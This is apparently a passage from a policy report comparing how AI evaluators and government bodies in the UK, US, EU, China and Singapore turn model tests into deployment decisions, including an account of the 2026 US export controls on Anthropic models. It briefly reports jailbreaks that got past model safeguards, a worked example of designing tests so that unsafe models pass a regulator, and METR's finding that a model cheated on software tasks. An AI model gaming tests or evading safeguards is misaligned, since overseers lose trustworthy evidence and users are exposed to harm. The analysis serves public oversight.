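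Lizzeri's theory is a poor fit for most AI evaluation today. METR takes no payment from developers, and government testers don't aim to make a profit. Developers also don't fully know what their models can do, which is much of the reason for testing them. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026) studies a monopoly certifier hired by sellers who are only partly informed about their own products. The certifier reveals everything the sellers already know but deliberately produces too little new test data, because more informative tests benefit sellers with good prospects most, and it would have to leave them a larger share of the gains. If frontier evaluation became a profitable business with one dominant firm, shallow testing might be a bigger worry than vague grades.

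A certifier that only wants to inform the public may also have reason to issue a simple verdict. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2014), in *Coarse Grades*, assumed such a certifier, but one that can't force anyone to take part. Suppose quality again runs evenly from 0 to 100, and applying costs a seller the equivalent of 40 points. If the certifier publishes exact scores, only sellers above 80 apply. If it publishes only whether sellers reached a pass mark of 50, everyone in the top half applies, because a seller scoring 55 can share the reputation of one scoring 95. The public's average squared error in estimating quality falls by about half. They also looked at environmental and similar product labels in OECD countries, and found fine or exact grades on only 5 of 174 voluntary labels, but on all 5 mandatory ones.

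If AI developers are free to refuse testing, an evaluator who publishes every embarrassing detail may not be given the next model to test. A law requiring developers to submit their models for testing would remove this reason for withholding detail.

### Steering with honest findings

An evaluator who publishes findings but makes no recommendation can still influence the decision through the design of the test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how large this influence can be when the tester reports every result truthfully and the decision-maker knows exactly what the tester is doing. Its main example is a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to run to persuade a judge, but the numbers apply directly to AI models.

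Suppose 30 of every 100 models are safe, and a regulator approves a model if it is at least 50 percent confident that the model is safe. With no test it approves none. With a perfect test it approves 30. A tester who wants as many approvals as possible designs a test that every safe model passes, and that unsafe models pass with probability 3/7:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 30 safe models | 30 | 0 |
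| 70 unsafe models | 70 × 3/7 = 30 | 70 × 4/7 = 40 |

Of 100 models, 70 are unsafe. Sixty models pass the test, and half of those are safe. A pass therefore gives the regulator exactly 50 percent confidence that a model is safe, and it approves all 60. It is right about 30 of the models it approves and all 40 it rejects, for a total of 70. The regulator has gained nothing from the test, because it would also have been right about 70 models if it had rejected all 100.

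Such a test doesn't have to look suspicious. If safe models never misbehave and unsafe ones misbehave in 2 percent of runs, an unsafe model has a 43 percent chance of completing 42 runs without misbehaving, which is almost 3/7. The tester only has to stop after 42 runs and report that number. After 300 runs, about 0.2 percent of unsafe models would still have no recorded misbehavior.

A tester has less influence over a stricter regulator. If the regulator demanded 90 percent confidence, the tester could get at most 33 models approved, because no more than 3 unsafe ones could pass alongside the 30 safe ones. Robertson found that persuasion can work even on a judge who is extremely averse to losses, provided the prosecutor doesn't underestimate the aversion. If a tester designed the 42-run test for a regulator with a 50 percent standard but faced one with a 90 percent standard, it would get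 no models approved. A tester who prefers caution can use the same method to get safe models rejected. If 70 percent of models were safe, it could get 60 percent of all models rejected.

Of the four theories, this one fits the testing itself best, since whoever designs an evaluation chooses the number of runs, the computing budget and the scoring rule. Those choices involve value judgments even when the tester doesn't want to steer anybody. The theory's other assumptions fit less well. The regulator has to know the full design, and the tester must not hide results it dislikes. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite drug trials, whose designs researchers register in advance, as a case where this is realistic. A developer that tries several versions of a test and publishes one doesn't meet the condition. Both sides also have to agree before testing on how many models are safe. *Data-Driven Persuasion*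 (2025) drops the assumption that the prosecutor knows how common guilt is, but still assumes that the judge knows. With frontier models, neither the tester nor the regulator knows how many are safe.

Not all of these failures help the regulator. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that the tester couldn't gain more by communicating in any other way, as long as the regulator reasons correctly from what it knows. A regulator that took every pass at face value could approve far more than 60 models. It can protect itself by specifying the number of runs or by running further tests on the models that pass.

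Kamenica and Gentzkow also proved that a tester can replace any test report with a bare "approve" or "reject" and get the same decisions. So if there is a single regulator and the tester knows its threshold, adding the findings to the verdict wouldn't change the decision. But the developer and the government at the start of this section have different thresholds. If the verdict is based on the developer's 5 percent threshold, the government can't tell from it whether the risk is 4 percent or 0.4 percent.

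## What are government testing bodies empowered to say and do?

Kamenica and Gentzkow's regulator must approve or reject every model. Few government testers work for a body that makes such decisions. The British institute sees an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, and the same was true of its US counterpart under the agreements it announced in May 2026. The European Commission can compel access and restrict a model, but it doesn't license models in advance. China requires approval before a chatbot opens to the public, and the test for that approval mainly covers what the chatbot says.

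### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government founded UK AISI in November 2023. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, sets out its mandate to test advanced models, do research and share information, but not to regulate. Its evaluations would not be pass/fail tests, set conditions for deployment or aim to call any system "safe", and the institute would not be responsible for release decisions. The department also warned that evaluations might not find the limits of a model's abilities or show that its safeguards work.

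The department ruled out certificates and binding decisions, but it did not forbid the institute to advise against a release. It wanted the tests to act as an "early warning system" for some of the most worrying risks, and it was working on ways for companies to respond to the results. An institute can warn about one model without vouching for another. A needless warning mostly harms the developer, while a mistaken certificate could falsely reassure everyone who uses the model.

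The AI Security Institute now describes itself as a research organisation that informs governments "so they can keep the public safe". It also works closely with AI companies to "support their safety-related decisions". That support could range from a list of bugs to private advice about a launch date. Outsiders would have trouble finding out what it includes, because the institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain companies and government agencies (The Star, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026, reprinted from the New York Times).

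The institute's published findings have become more useful. It released its first results in May 2024, on five models already on the market. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported that all five were highly vulnerable to basic methods of getting past their safeguards, but that the institute would not name them. Customers could not tell from the results which product to avoid. In April 2026, the institute published findings on a named model, Anthropic's Mythos, six days after the company announced it. Anthropic was withholding Mythos from the public at the time, and the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to it.

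Companies gave that access voluntarily. In 2024, Computer Weekly cited a Politico report that three of the four major developers had failed to give the institute the pre-release access they had promised to their latest models. Access has improved since then, and the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before launch, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) stresses that access still depends on the companies' goodwill. The time allowed for testing can also be short. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that UK AISI and Apollo Research each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the institute estimates that its most thorough testing takes several weeks. The institute's researchers also don't learn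 how companies train their top models.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that a voluntary system can't ensure that the institute sees new models before launch, that companies report incidents, or that there is "action when public and company safety assessments differ". The last gap seems the most serious, because the developer's view prevails when it disagrees with the institute, whereas a developer that agrees something is wrong has its own reasons to fix it.

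The institute's mandate does not mention advice on whether to release a model, but politicians have given such advice. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced in October that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. In the same announcement, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." This is a kind of deployment recommendation, but it applies to every model and leaves each company to judge whether its controls are adequate.

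On 30 November, at the Prime Minister's request, the institute published a letter that had briefed him on the growing risks. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute described current safety methods as having "significant limitations" and saw no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems. This went beyond reporting test results to a conclusion about risk across the whole field. The Prime Minister then drew the policy conclusion himself, calling for an international agreement. He also offered companies the institute's expertise for independent evaluation, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), without requiring them to accept it.

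The government has been reluctant to turn the institute into a regulator. When a peer asked in October 2025 whether it would get binding regulatory functions, a minister replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). The government's programme of bills for 2026 contained no standalone AI bill. In October 2026, though, ministers added a clause on AI to a cybersecurity bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), which is critical of the clause, says it would let the government inspect AI companies, test their models, require them to run tests and punish those that refuse. *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* (Telecompaper) describes a narrower aim of learning how AI-related cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats, with detailed rules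 and consultation to follow. The bill had not become law by the end of November.

### CAISI

The US testing body grew out of a 2023 executive order as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards but doesn't regulate companies. Its director, Chris Fall, describes its work as "independent, rigorous measurement science".

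CAISI gets access to unreleased models through agreements with individual developers. OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs in 2024. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and a spokesperson said the two older partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The government had renegotiated the older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. New political priorities can therefore alter what CAISI looks for without a change in the law.

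The agreements give CAISI some things that a private evaluator would struggle to get. Developers often supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Experts from across the government can take part and test models in classified settings. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. An evaluator may need secret information to judge whether a model would help a foreign army or a terrorist group, and NIST's arrangement lets that information stay inside the government.

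According to NIST, the agreements are for sharing information, driving "voluntary product improvements", and giving the government a clear picture of AI capabilities and international competition. The first two are meant to help the developer make its own decision, and the third informs officials. None of these purposes requires CAISI to recommend for or against a launch, though NIST does not mention any ban on private advice. CAISI is also the industry's main government contact for testing, which makes cooperation easier but may make CAISI slower to publish something that would embarrass a partner.

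CAISI doesn't need permission to test a model with published weights. This helps explain how it could evaluate DeepSeek, which publishes its weights and has no such agreement with CAISI. A developer of closed models can withhold its next model from CAISI. CAISI is also limited by its budget, which was due to be about $10 million in 2026, roughly a ninth of UK AISI's £66 million a year. All of this describes CAISI before the changes that followed Executive Order 14409 and the events of June 2026.

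### The European Commission and its scientific panel

The European Commission holds the European Union's strongest powers over frontier models and uses them through its AI Office. The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class presumed to include any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

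The Act separates the experts who raise an alarm from the officials who act on it:

1. **Alert (Article 90).** A scientific panel of experts, who must be independent of AI developers, may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel has to set out the facts and its reasons.
2. **Evaluation (Article 92).** After consulting a board of national representatives, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, including members of the panel. The Commission can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code.
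3. **Measures (Article 93).** The Commission may require the developer to comply with its duties or to reduce the risk. It may also restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

A developer that refuses access or ignores a required measure risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer first, and the Commission can make the developer's promises in that dialogue binding.

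In this report's terms, the panel's alert is a risk conclusion. The panel doesn't have to propose a remedy, and the Commission doesn't have to act on the alert. The panel can therefore raise a suspicion without first deciding whether it would justify taking a product away from millions of people. An alert can still start an investigation that ends in an order, though the Commission can also investigate without an alert.

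A developer may put a model on the European market without approval from the AI Office, so a restriction will often come after people have started using it. If the model's weights have been published, a recall can't retrieve the copies that people have already downloaded.

Developers and the outsiders they bring in do most of the testing before release. Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories are expected to use independent external evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or they searched early and found nobody qualified. These evaluators have no powers over the company, which decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable and then reports to the AI Office.

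The Code asks signatories to give evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify what this means in practice. It allows for "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, and they match these to three levels of access:

- At the lowest level, evaluators can send the model questions and read its answers, with minimal information about how the developer built it. Charnock and colleagues think this might do for a minor update.
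- At the middle level, they get a limited view of the model's internal workings and substantial information. This might suit a model that is much more capable than the one before it.
- At the highest level, they can examine the internal workings fully and retrain the model. This might suit a very large jump in ability, or a case where the deployment decision depends on the results.

Limited access weakens a recommendation to release a model more than it weakens a warning. An evaluator who can only prompt the model and read its answers may still have enough evidence to report a weakness, since one successful attack proves that the attack works. The same evaluator would have much less basis for advising a company to release it, because the model may have dangerous abilities that its answers don't reveal.

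### Approval in China, self-testing in Singapore

In China, officials use test results to help decide whether a service may launch. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a company to complete a security assessment before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The company runs the assessment itself or hires someone to do it, then files the results with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials review the filing and can test the service themselves.

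A technical document set the assessment's pass marks in February 2024, and a national standard replaced it in November 2025. Under the 2024 rules, the assessor needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. People check the model's answers to at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 percent must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer. The 5 percent limit prevents a chatbot that refuses everything from passing.

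The state has already set the threshold, so the assessor doesn't have to choose one. If 80 of 1,000 answers are unacceptable, the assessor reports a pass on that test, and if 120 are, a fail. But someone still has to decide which answers are unacceptable, in categories that include political content, discrimination and violations of other people's rights. A model could score 99 percent and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. The rules also exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so this kind of approval provides little information about the risks of internal use.

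AI Verify, which Singapore's government launched in 2022, is a voluntary testing framework and software toolkit. Companies use it to test their own AI systems against principles such as fairness and transparency. The government does not use it to approve systems, set ethical standards, or guarantee that a tested system is safe. Customers can use the resulting report as they see fit, and no official has to act on it.

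| | Legal basis | Access to models | Output | Publication | Who may act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Part of a government department, no statutory powers | Voluntary | Findings and some risk conclusions | Selective, with much kept private | The developer, or ministers using other powers |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Part of NIST, agreements with developers | Voluntary | Evaluations and feedback | Selective | The developer, or other parts of government |
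| EU scientific panel | AI Act, Article 90 | Through the AI Office, if appointed to evaluate | Reasoned alert | Limited by confidentiality rules | The Commission |
| European Commission | AI Act, Articles 92 and 93 | Can compel | Evaluations and binding measures | Limited by confidentiality rules | The Commission |
| China's internet regulator | Interim Measures of 2023 | A condition of public launch | Approval or refusal | Lists of approved services | The regulator |
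| Singapore's AI Verify | Voluntary framework | Companies test their own systems | Test report | Up to the company | The company and its customers |

### The same finding with and without power behind it

In spring 2026, testers at UK AISI got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. They told the company, as they usually do. Xander Davies, who leads the team, told the New York Times that companies try to fix such problems and report back. If the European AI Office had reported the same finding, the evidence would be identical, but the developer would also have to think about what the AI Office might do next.

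A hypothetical company with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion shows how much the power to fine can matter. The company is convinced that a finding exaggerates the danger of its model. Suspending sales while it strengthens the safeguards would cost €200 million, and ignoring the finding would cost about €50 million in bad publicity. It would therefore keep selling if the finding came from UK AISI. The AI Office, however, could also fine it up to 3 percent of turnover, or €1.5 billion. Even a 20 percent chance of the full fine has an expected cost of €300 million, so the company would suspend sales if the finding came from the AI Office.

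The company has learned nothing more about its model in the second case. It changed its mind because of who wrote the sentence. That is a gain for the public if the testers are right, since the company was ignoring harm to other people. If they are wrong, a sound product has disappeared for a while and €200 million has gone with it. (Real fines may fall well below the maximum, and a dialogue would probably come first, so the threat would usually be weaker than this.)

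A testing body with more power should therefore be more careful about what it claims. Rudner argued that the evidence needed for a claim depends on how bad a mistake would be, and a false alarm does more harm when it can take a product off the market. The AI Act reflects this to some extent, since the Commission can demand that a developer mitigate a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". UK AISI can publish an early, worrying result with a warning about its uncertainty. A reader might reasonably trust the Commission's finding more, but would probably have to wait longer for it, and a few months is a long time for a frontier model.

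A testing body's legal power also changes what developers are willing to reveal. A company that shares an unfinished model with an institute that can't block its launch may get free help with security. If the institute could block the launch, the company's lawyers might tell its engineers to answer only the questions they were asked. Legal requirements can guarantee testers a minimum of access, but they can't make developers volunteer information that testers don't know to ask for.

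Critics of the British proposals worry about losing access to the models altogether. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11 percent in the EU. These figures aren't good evidence about compulsory testing, though, because Britain could not require testing when the delays occurred.

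The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, took the opposite view in 2024. It objected that UK AISI could neither stop an unsafe release nor attach conditions to one, and concluded that a testing regime is "only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute". That goes too far, because developers have fixed problems that UK AISI found, and its findings on Mythos were useful to security experts who had no say over the release. But fixing a bug usually costs far less than cancelling a launch, so these successes don't show what a developer would do if a finding threatened the release of a model worth billions.

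An evaluator's power over developers affects how they receive its findings, and affects how they receive its deployment recommendations even more. If UK AISI recommends a delay, the developer can reject that advice and defend its decision in public. The developer would probably take the same recommendation from the AI Office as the start of an enforcement case. A body that can issue orders therefore has trouble giving advice that the recipient feels free to ignore, whatever it calls that advice.

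The EU's panel avoids part of this problem because its experts can warn without ordering anything. The Commons committee wants something similar for Britain. It lists the lack of power to restrict or halt deployment as one of the gaps to fill, but it wants the government, accountable to Parliament and informed by research, to decide which risks society should accept. Under that plan, UK AISI could keep writing sentences like the one about the six hours, and a minister would have to explain to Parliament what the government did in response.

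## What happened in 2026 when the US government acted on model tests?

Until June 2026, CAISI's testing produced findings and, at most, advice. That month the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent department, used export law to force two of Anthropic's models off the market. Officials then relied partly on CAISI's tests to decide when the models could return. Ten days before the shutdown, President Trump had signed an executive order stating that it created no new power to license AI models.

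### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), tells several agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may help select those partners. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST, and the order doesn't mention CAISI.

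The NSA director's threshold determines which models the government wants to see early. The order contains no test for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release.

Section 3(c) adds that nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The section creates no new power, but it does not rule out blocking a release. A later clause preserves every agency's existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

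### Three days online

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and was released only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and its own staff had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch, and none had found a general way past them.

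Accounts differ on whether the government had endorsed the launch. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had approved the release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites another source, who claimed only that officials knew the date and did not object. Only approval would have been a recommendation for release, though a company with a launch date might easily treat a lack of objection the same way.

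Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then got Fable 5 to do some security work that its safeguards should have blocked. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic about the problem, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June in a call with White House officials about something else. The officials referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

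The next day, according to a source at Anthropic, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic argued instead of complying. At 5:21 pm it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so by about 10 pm it had switched off both models for everyone.

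### The evidence behind the controls

Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. According to Reuters, which saw the letter, Lutnick cited a danger that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. The public has not seen the findings behind this conclusion about risk.

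In July, a House committee questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), about this. According to S&P Global (2026), he said "It wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he replied that assessment was a job for another part of the department, and named CAISI. His answer does not make clear whether CAISI had examined the bypass before the letter went out. In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official said that the government ran its own tests once it became apparent that the issue needed attention, but was just as vague about the timing. The government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but it is unclear whether it tested Amazon's bypass before it imposed the controls.

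Officials also had reasons unrelated to Amazon's test. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos, then added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications firm, had ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. A source quoted by Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, also linked the controls partly to suspected Chinese access. These suspicions would explain why the order covered Mythos 5. That model never had most of Fable 5's safeguards, so a way around them is a poor reason to restrict it.

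Anthropic disputed that the bypass was dangerous. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same software flaws. Amazon's report contained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce it. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. If they were right, the bypass added almost nothing to what attackers could already do.

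An administration official answered that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. Anthropic was comparing this bypass's output with what other models produce, while officials seem to have worried more about the abilities a better bypass might unlock. Both are reasonable responses to the same finding. A narrow bypass found within two days of launch is some evidence that a broad one exists, but thousands of hours of attacks that failed to find a broad one are probably stronger evidence against it. Neither side published an estimate of how likely a broad bypass was, although the decision depended heavily on that likelihood.

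### Repair and return

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. The US official told Axios that the engineers tried to show they had already solved the problem. CAISI and the NSA said the changes weren't good enough. Anthropic made further fixes, and the heads of various agencies gradually approved them.

On 26 June, Lutnick let a limited group of organisations use Mythos 5 again. He wrote that he had determined appropriate safeguards were in place, but reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026) reported that the Pentagon and the NSA had still not approved Fable 5 three days later. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, citing BIS's evaluation of the remaining risk that the models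 would reach the wrong hands. Fable 5 became available again the next day.

The public knows CAISI's view of the repaired safeguards only second-hand. Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". The US official says CAISI rejected an earlier round of fixes. Both accounts could be accurate, because safeguards can be the strongest on the market and still fall short of what a government wants for a particular model. But CAISI seems not to have published what it measured or what standard it applied.

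Anthropic published one result, that a newly trained filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of cases. That figure covers only this technique, and Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it is based on. The new filter also blocks more of customers' harmless requests during ordinary programming.

Lutnick based the withdrawal on more than the filter. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that his letter referred to Anthropic's agreement to look for and fix security risks, collaborate with the government on future releases, and notify it of malicious activity. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models, along with staff and computing power. Those promises may well make later models safer, but they have little bearing on how well Fable 5's safeguards worked in June. Lutnick could have learned from a CAISI report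 whether the filter worked, but not what to ask for in return for lifting the controls.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned an open launch for its next model, GPT-5.6. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's partial concession to Anthropic, it instead released the model to a small group of partners at the government's request. Each partner needed individual approval, according to The Next Web (2026). Lutnick wanted all relevant parts of the government to test and approve the model, according to Axios reporting quoted in the blog post *Fables*.

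OpenAI complied but objected publicly. It called the limited preview a short-term step and said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch, which followed that month.

The government apparently never ordered OpenAI to do anything. Its request was technically a deployment recommendation, to restrict the model for now, and OpenAI accepted it. But this was two weeks after Lutnick had forced OpenAI's main rival to withdraw its best models. When a congressman asked what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. A company that hears this will have trouble treating a Commerce Department request as advice.

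The public learned more about GPT-5.6 from a private evaluator than from the government. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, cheated on software tasks at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. Officials were reportedly concerned about cybersecurity, but they did not publish their results, so outsiders cannot tell whether they looked at cheating or whether it affected the decision.

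### The unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409 gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. The administration reportedly completed it in early August but did not release it. It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News. A month later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic questions that remained unanswered, including which models the framework covers and who has a copy.

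| Step | Who measured | Who judged the risk | Who decided | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls, 12 June | For the bypass, Amazon and possibly the government | Commerce Department, with the NSA already pressing for controls | Lutnick | The letter, through the press |
| Partial relief, 26 June | CAISI and the NSA | Commerce Department | Lutnick | The letter, through the press |
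| Withdrawal, 30 June | CAISI and the NSA | BIS and the heads of other agencies | Lutnick | Lutnick's statement and Anthropic's account |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, 26 June | Government agencies | Unclear | OpenAI, at the government's request | OpenAI's announcement |
| Broad release of GPT-5.6, July | Government agencies | Unclear | OpenAI, after government approval | News of the approval |
| Framework, August | Agencies, using a classified test | The NSA director, on which models are covered | Formally the developer | That the framework exists |

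Keeping the hacking tests secret is easy to defend, because attackers could learn from them and developers could train their models to do well on them. Those reasons don't apply to the timetable, the list of agencies that must agree, or the kind of result that leads officials to ask for a delay. A developer that knew these things could test its own model months ahead and fix it or postpone the launch. Without this information, it has to keep asking officials, as OpenAI did in daily technical discussions before its broad release.

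Conner also asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which matters to UK AISI because it depends on developers' goodwill. The United States has reportedly asked for its agencies to test new models before the British institute does. The institute already gets little time with a model before launch, and waiting for the US tests could use up most of it. A second set of tests is especially valuable when the first tester keeps its results secret, because the second set may be the only one others see.

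### CAISI after June

CAISI used to publish some of its work. In a 2026 report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, it listed its own tests and the developer's reported results as separate sources, described its benchmarks and explained how it had run them. Readers could use its evidence to disagree with its conclusions.

By August the public reports on AI systems' safety had stopped, and members of Congress were asking why. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that the Commerce Department hired a director for CAISI in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with the administration's use of "super intelligence" for AI.

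In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. Lutnick had also invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. One was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who had taken part in the June talks with Anthropic. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office.

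Critics quoted in the story fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the President could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which it needs. Both could happen, because a centre with more staff and direct access to the White House might run better tests and have more influence over decisions while the public learned less about the results. The informality is itself a problem, because Congress can question a formal chain of command more easily than informal phone calls.

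Nobody has shown that the June episode caused any of these changes. The trouble over directors began in April, before the executive order, and a small agency that keeps losing people may stop producing reports for that reason alone. But once officials use test results to delay a launch, they have a new reason to keep those results private, because publishing them would let the developer's lawyers and rivals look for flaws in the decision.

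### Licensing or emergency response?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that the President now controls what standards frontier models must meet, who gets them early and when the public gets them, without a law from Congress or published rules. It gives a hypothetical example in which officials secretly name one political party a "trusted partner" before an election and leave out the other. There are also legal doubts. Export control experts told Reuters that companies generally give customers remote access to AI models, and export rules don't control remote access.

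The critics mainly object to how the government acted. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Proposals to write this power into law usually include similar limits.

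David Sacks, a White House adviser, defended the controls as a reluctant last step. In his account, reported by Fortune (2026), a trusted partner had found a hole in the safeguards, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have imposed the controls if Anthropic had paused access or started on a repair. *Fables* partly defends the staggered release of GPT-5.6, arguing that showing powerful models to many security officials may make the government more likely to recognise what the models can do.

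The defenders have the better argument about the first few days. An official who believes dangerous hacking abilities may be about to spread can't wait for a perfect test, and a mistaken pause of a few days is easier to reverse than a mistaken release. But that argument weakens every day, and it doesn't explain the silence after 30 June. By then the new filter was blocking the known technique almost every time, so a summary of CAISI's results would have given attackers little help.

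The episode is weaker evidence about combining measurement with decision-making than it might appear, because the government never fully combined them. CAISI and the NSA tested the repairs, and Lutnick made the decision. This arrangement probably fits the Red Book's distinction between assessment and management, with the two kept as separate activities inside one department. Outsiders still had no way to check whether the decision followed from the tests, and separating the two jobs does little for accountability if the findings stay secret.

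Legal power produced a quick repair. Anthropic retrained its filter in under three weeks, although it thought the bypass was minor. A tester without such power might have got the same repair more slowly, or not at all if Anthropic had decided it wasn't worth the inconvenience to customers. We don't know whether the repair prevented any attacks, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Fable 5 had stayed online. The government was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, so it may have treated the company more harshly than the evidence warranted. The delay to GPT-5.6 is some evidence against that explanation, but OpenAI received only a request, not an order like Anthropic's.

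CAISI could clear up part of this by publishing dated results of its June tests. Readers would then know whether the government tested the bypass before it acted, or relied on Amazon's report and tested afterwards.

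## Have private evaluators advised on release, and what came of it?

Unlike CAISI, which tests models for a government that can force them off the market, private evaluators have no power to enforce their advice, so a developer can release a model against it. In the clearest public case of such advice, Apollo Research advised Anthropic in 2025 not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, even inside the company. METR once insisted that it wasn't an auditor, but by 2026 it was publishing judgments of how much risk Anthropic's models posed and how well the company had supported its claims about them.

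### An early version of Claude Opus 4

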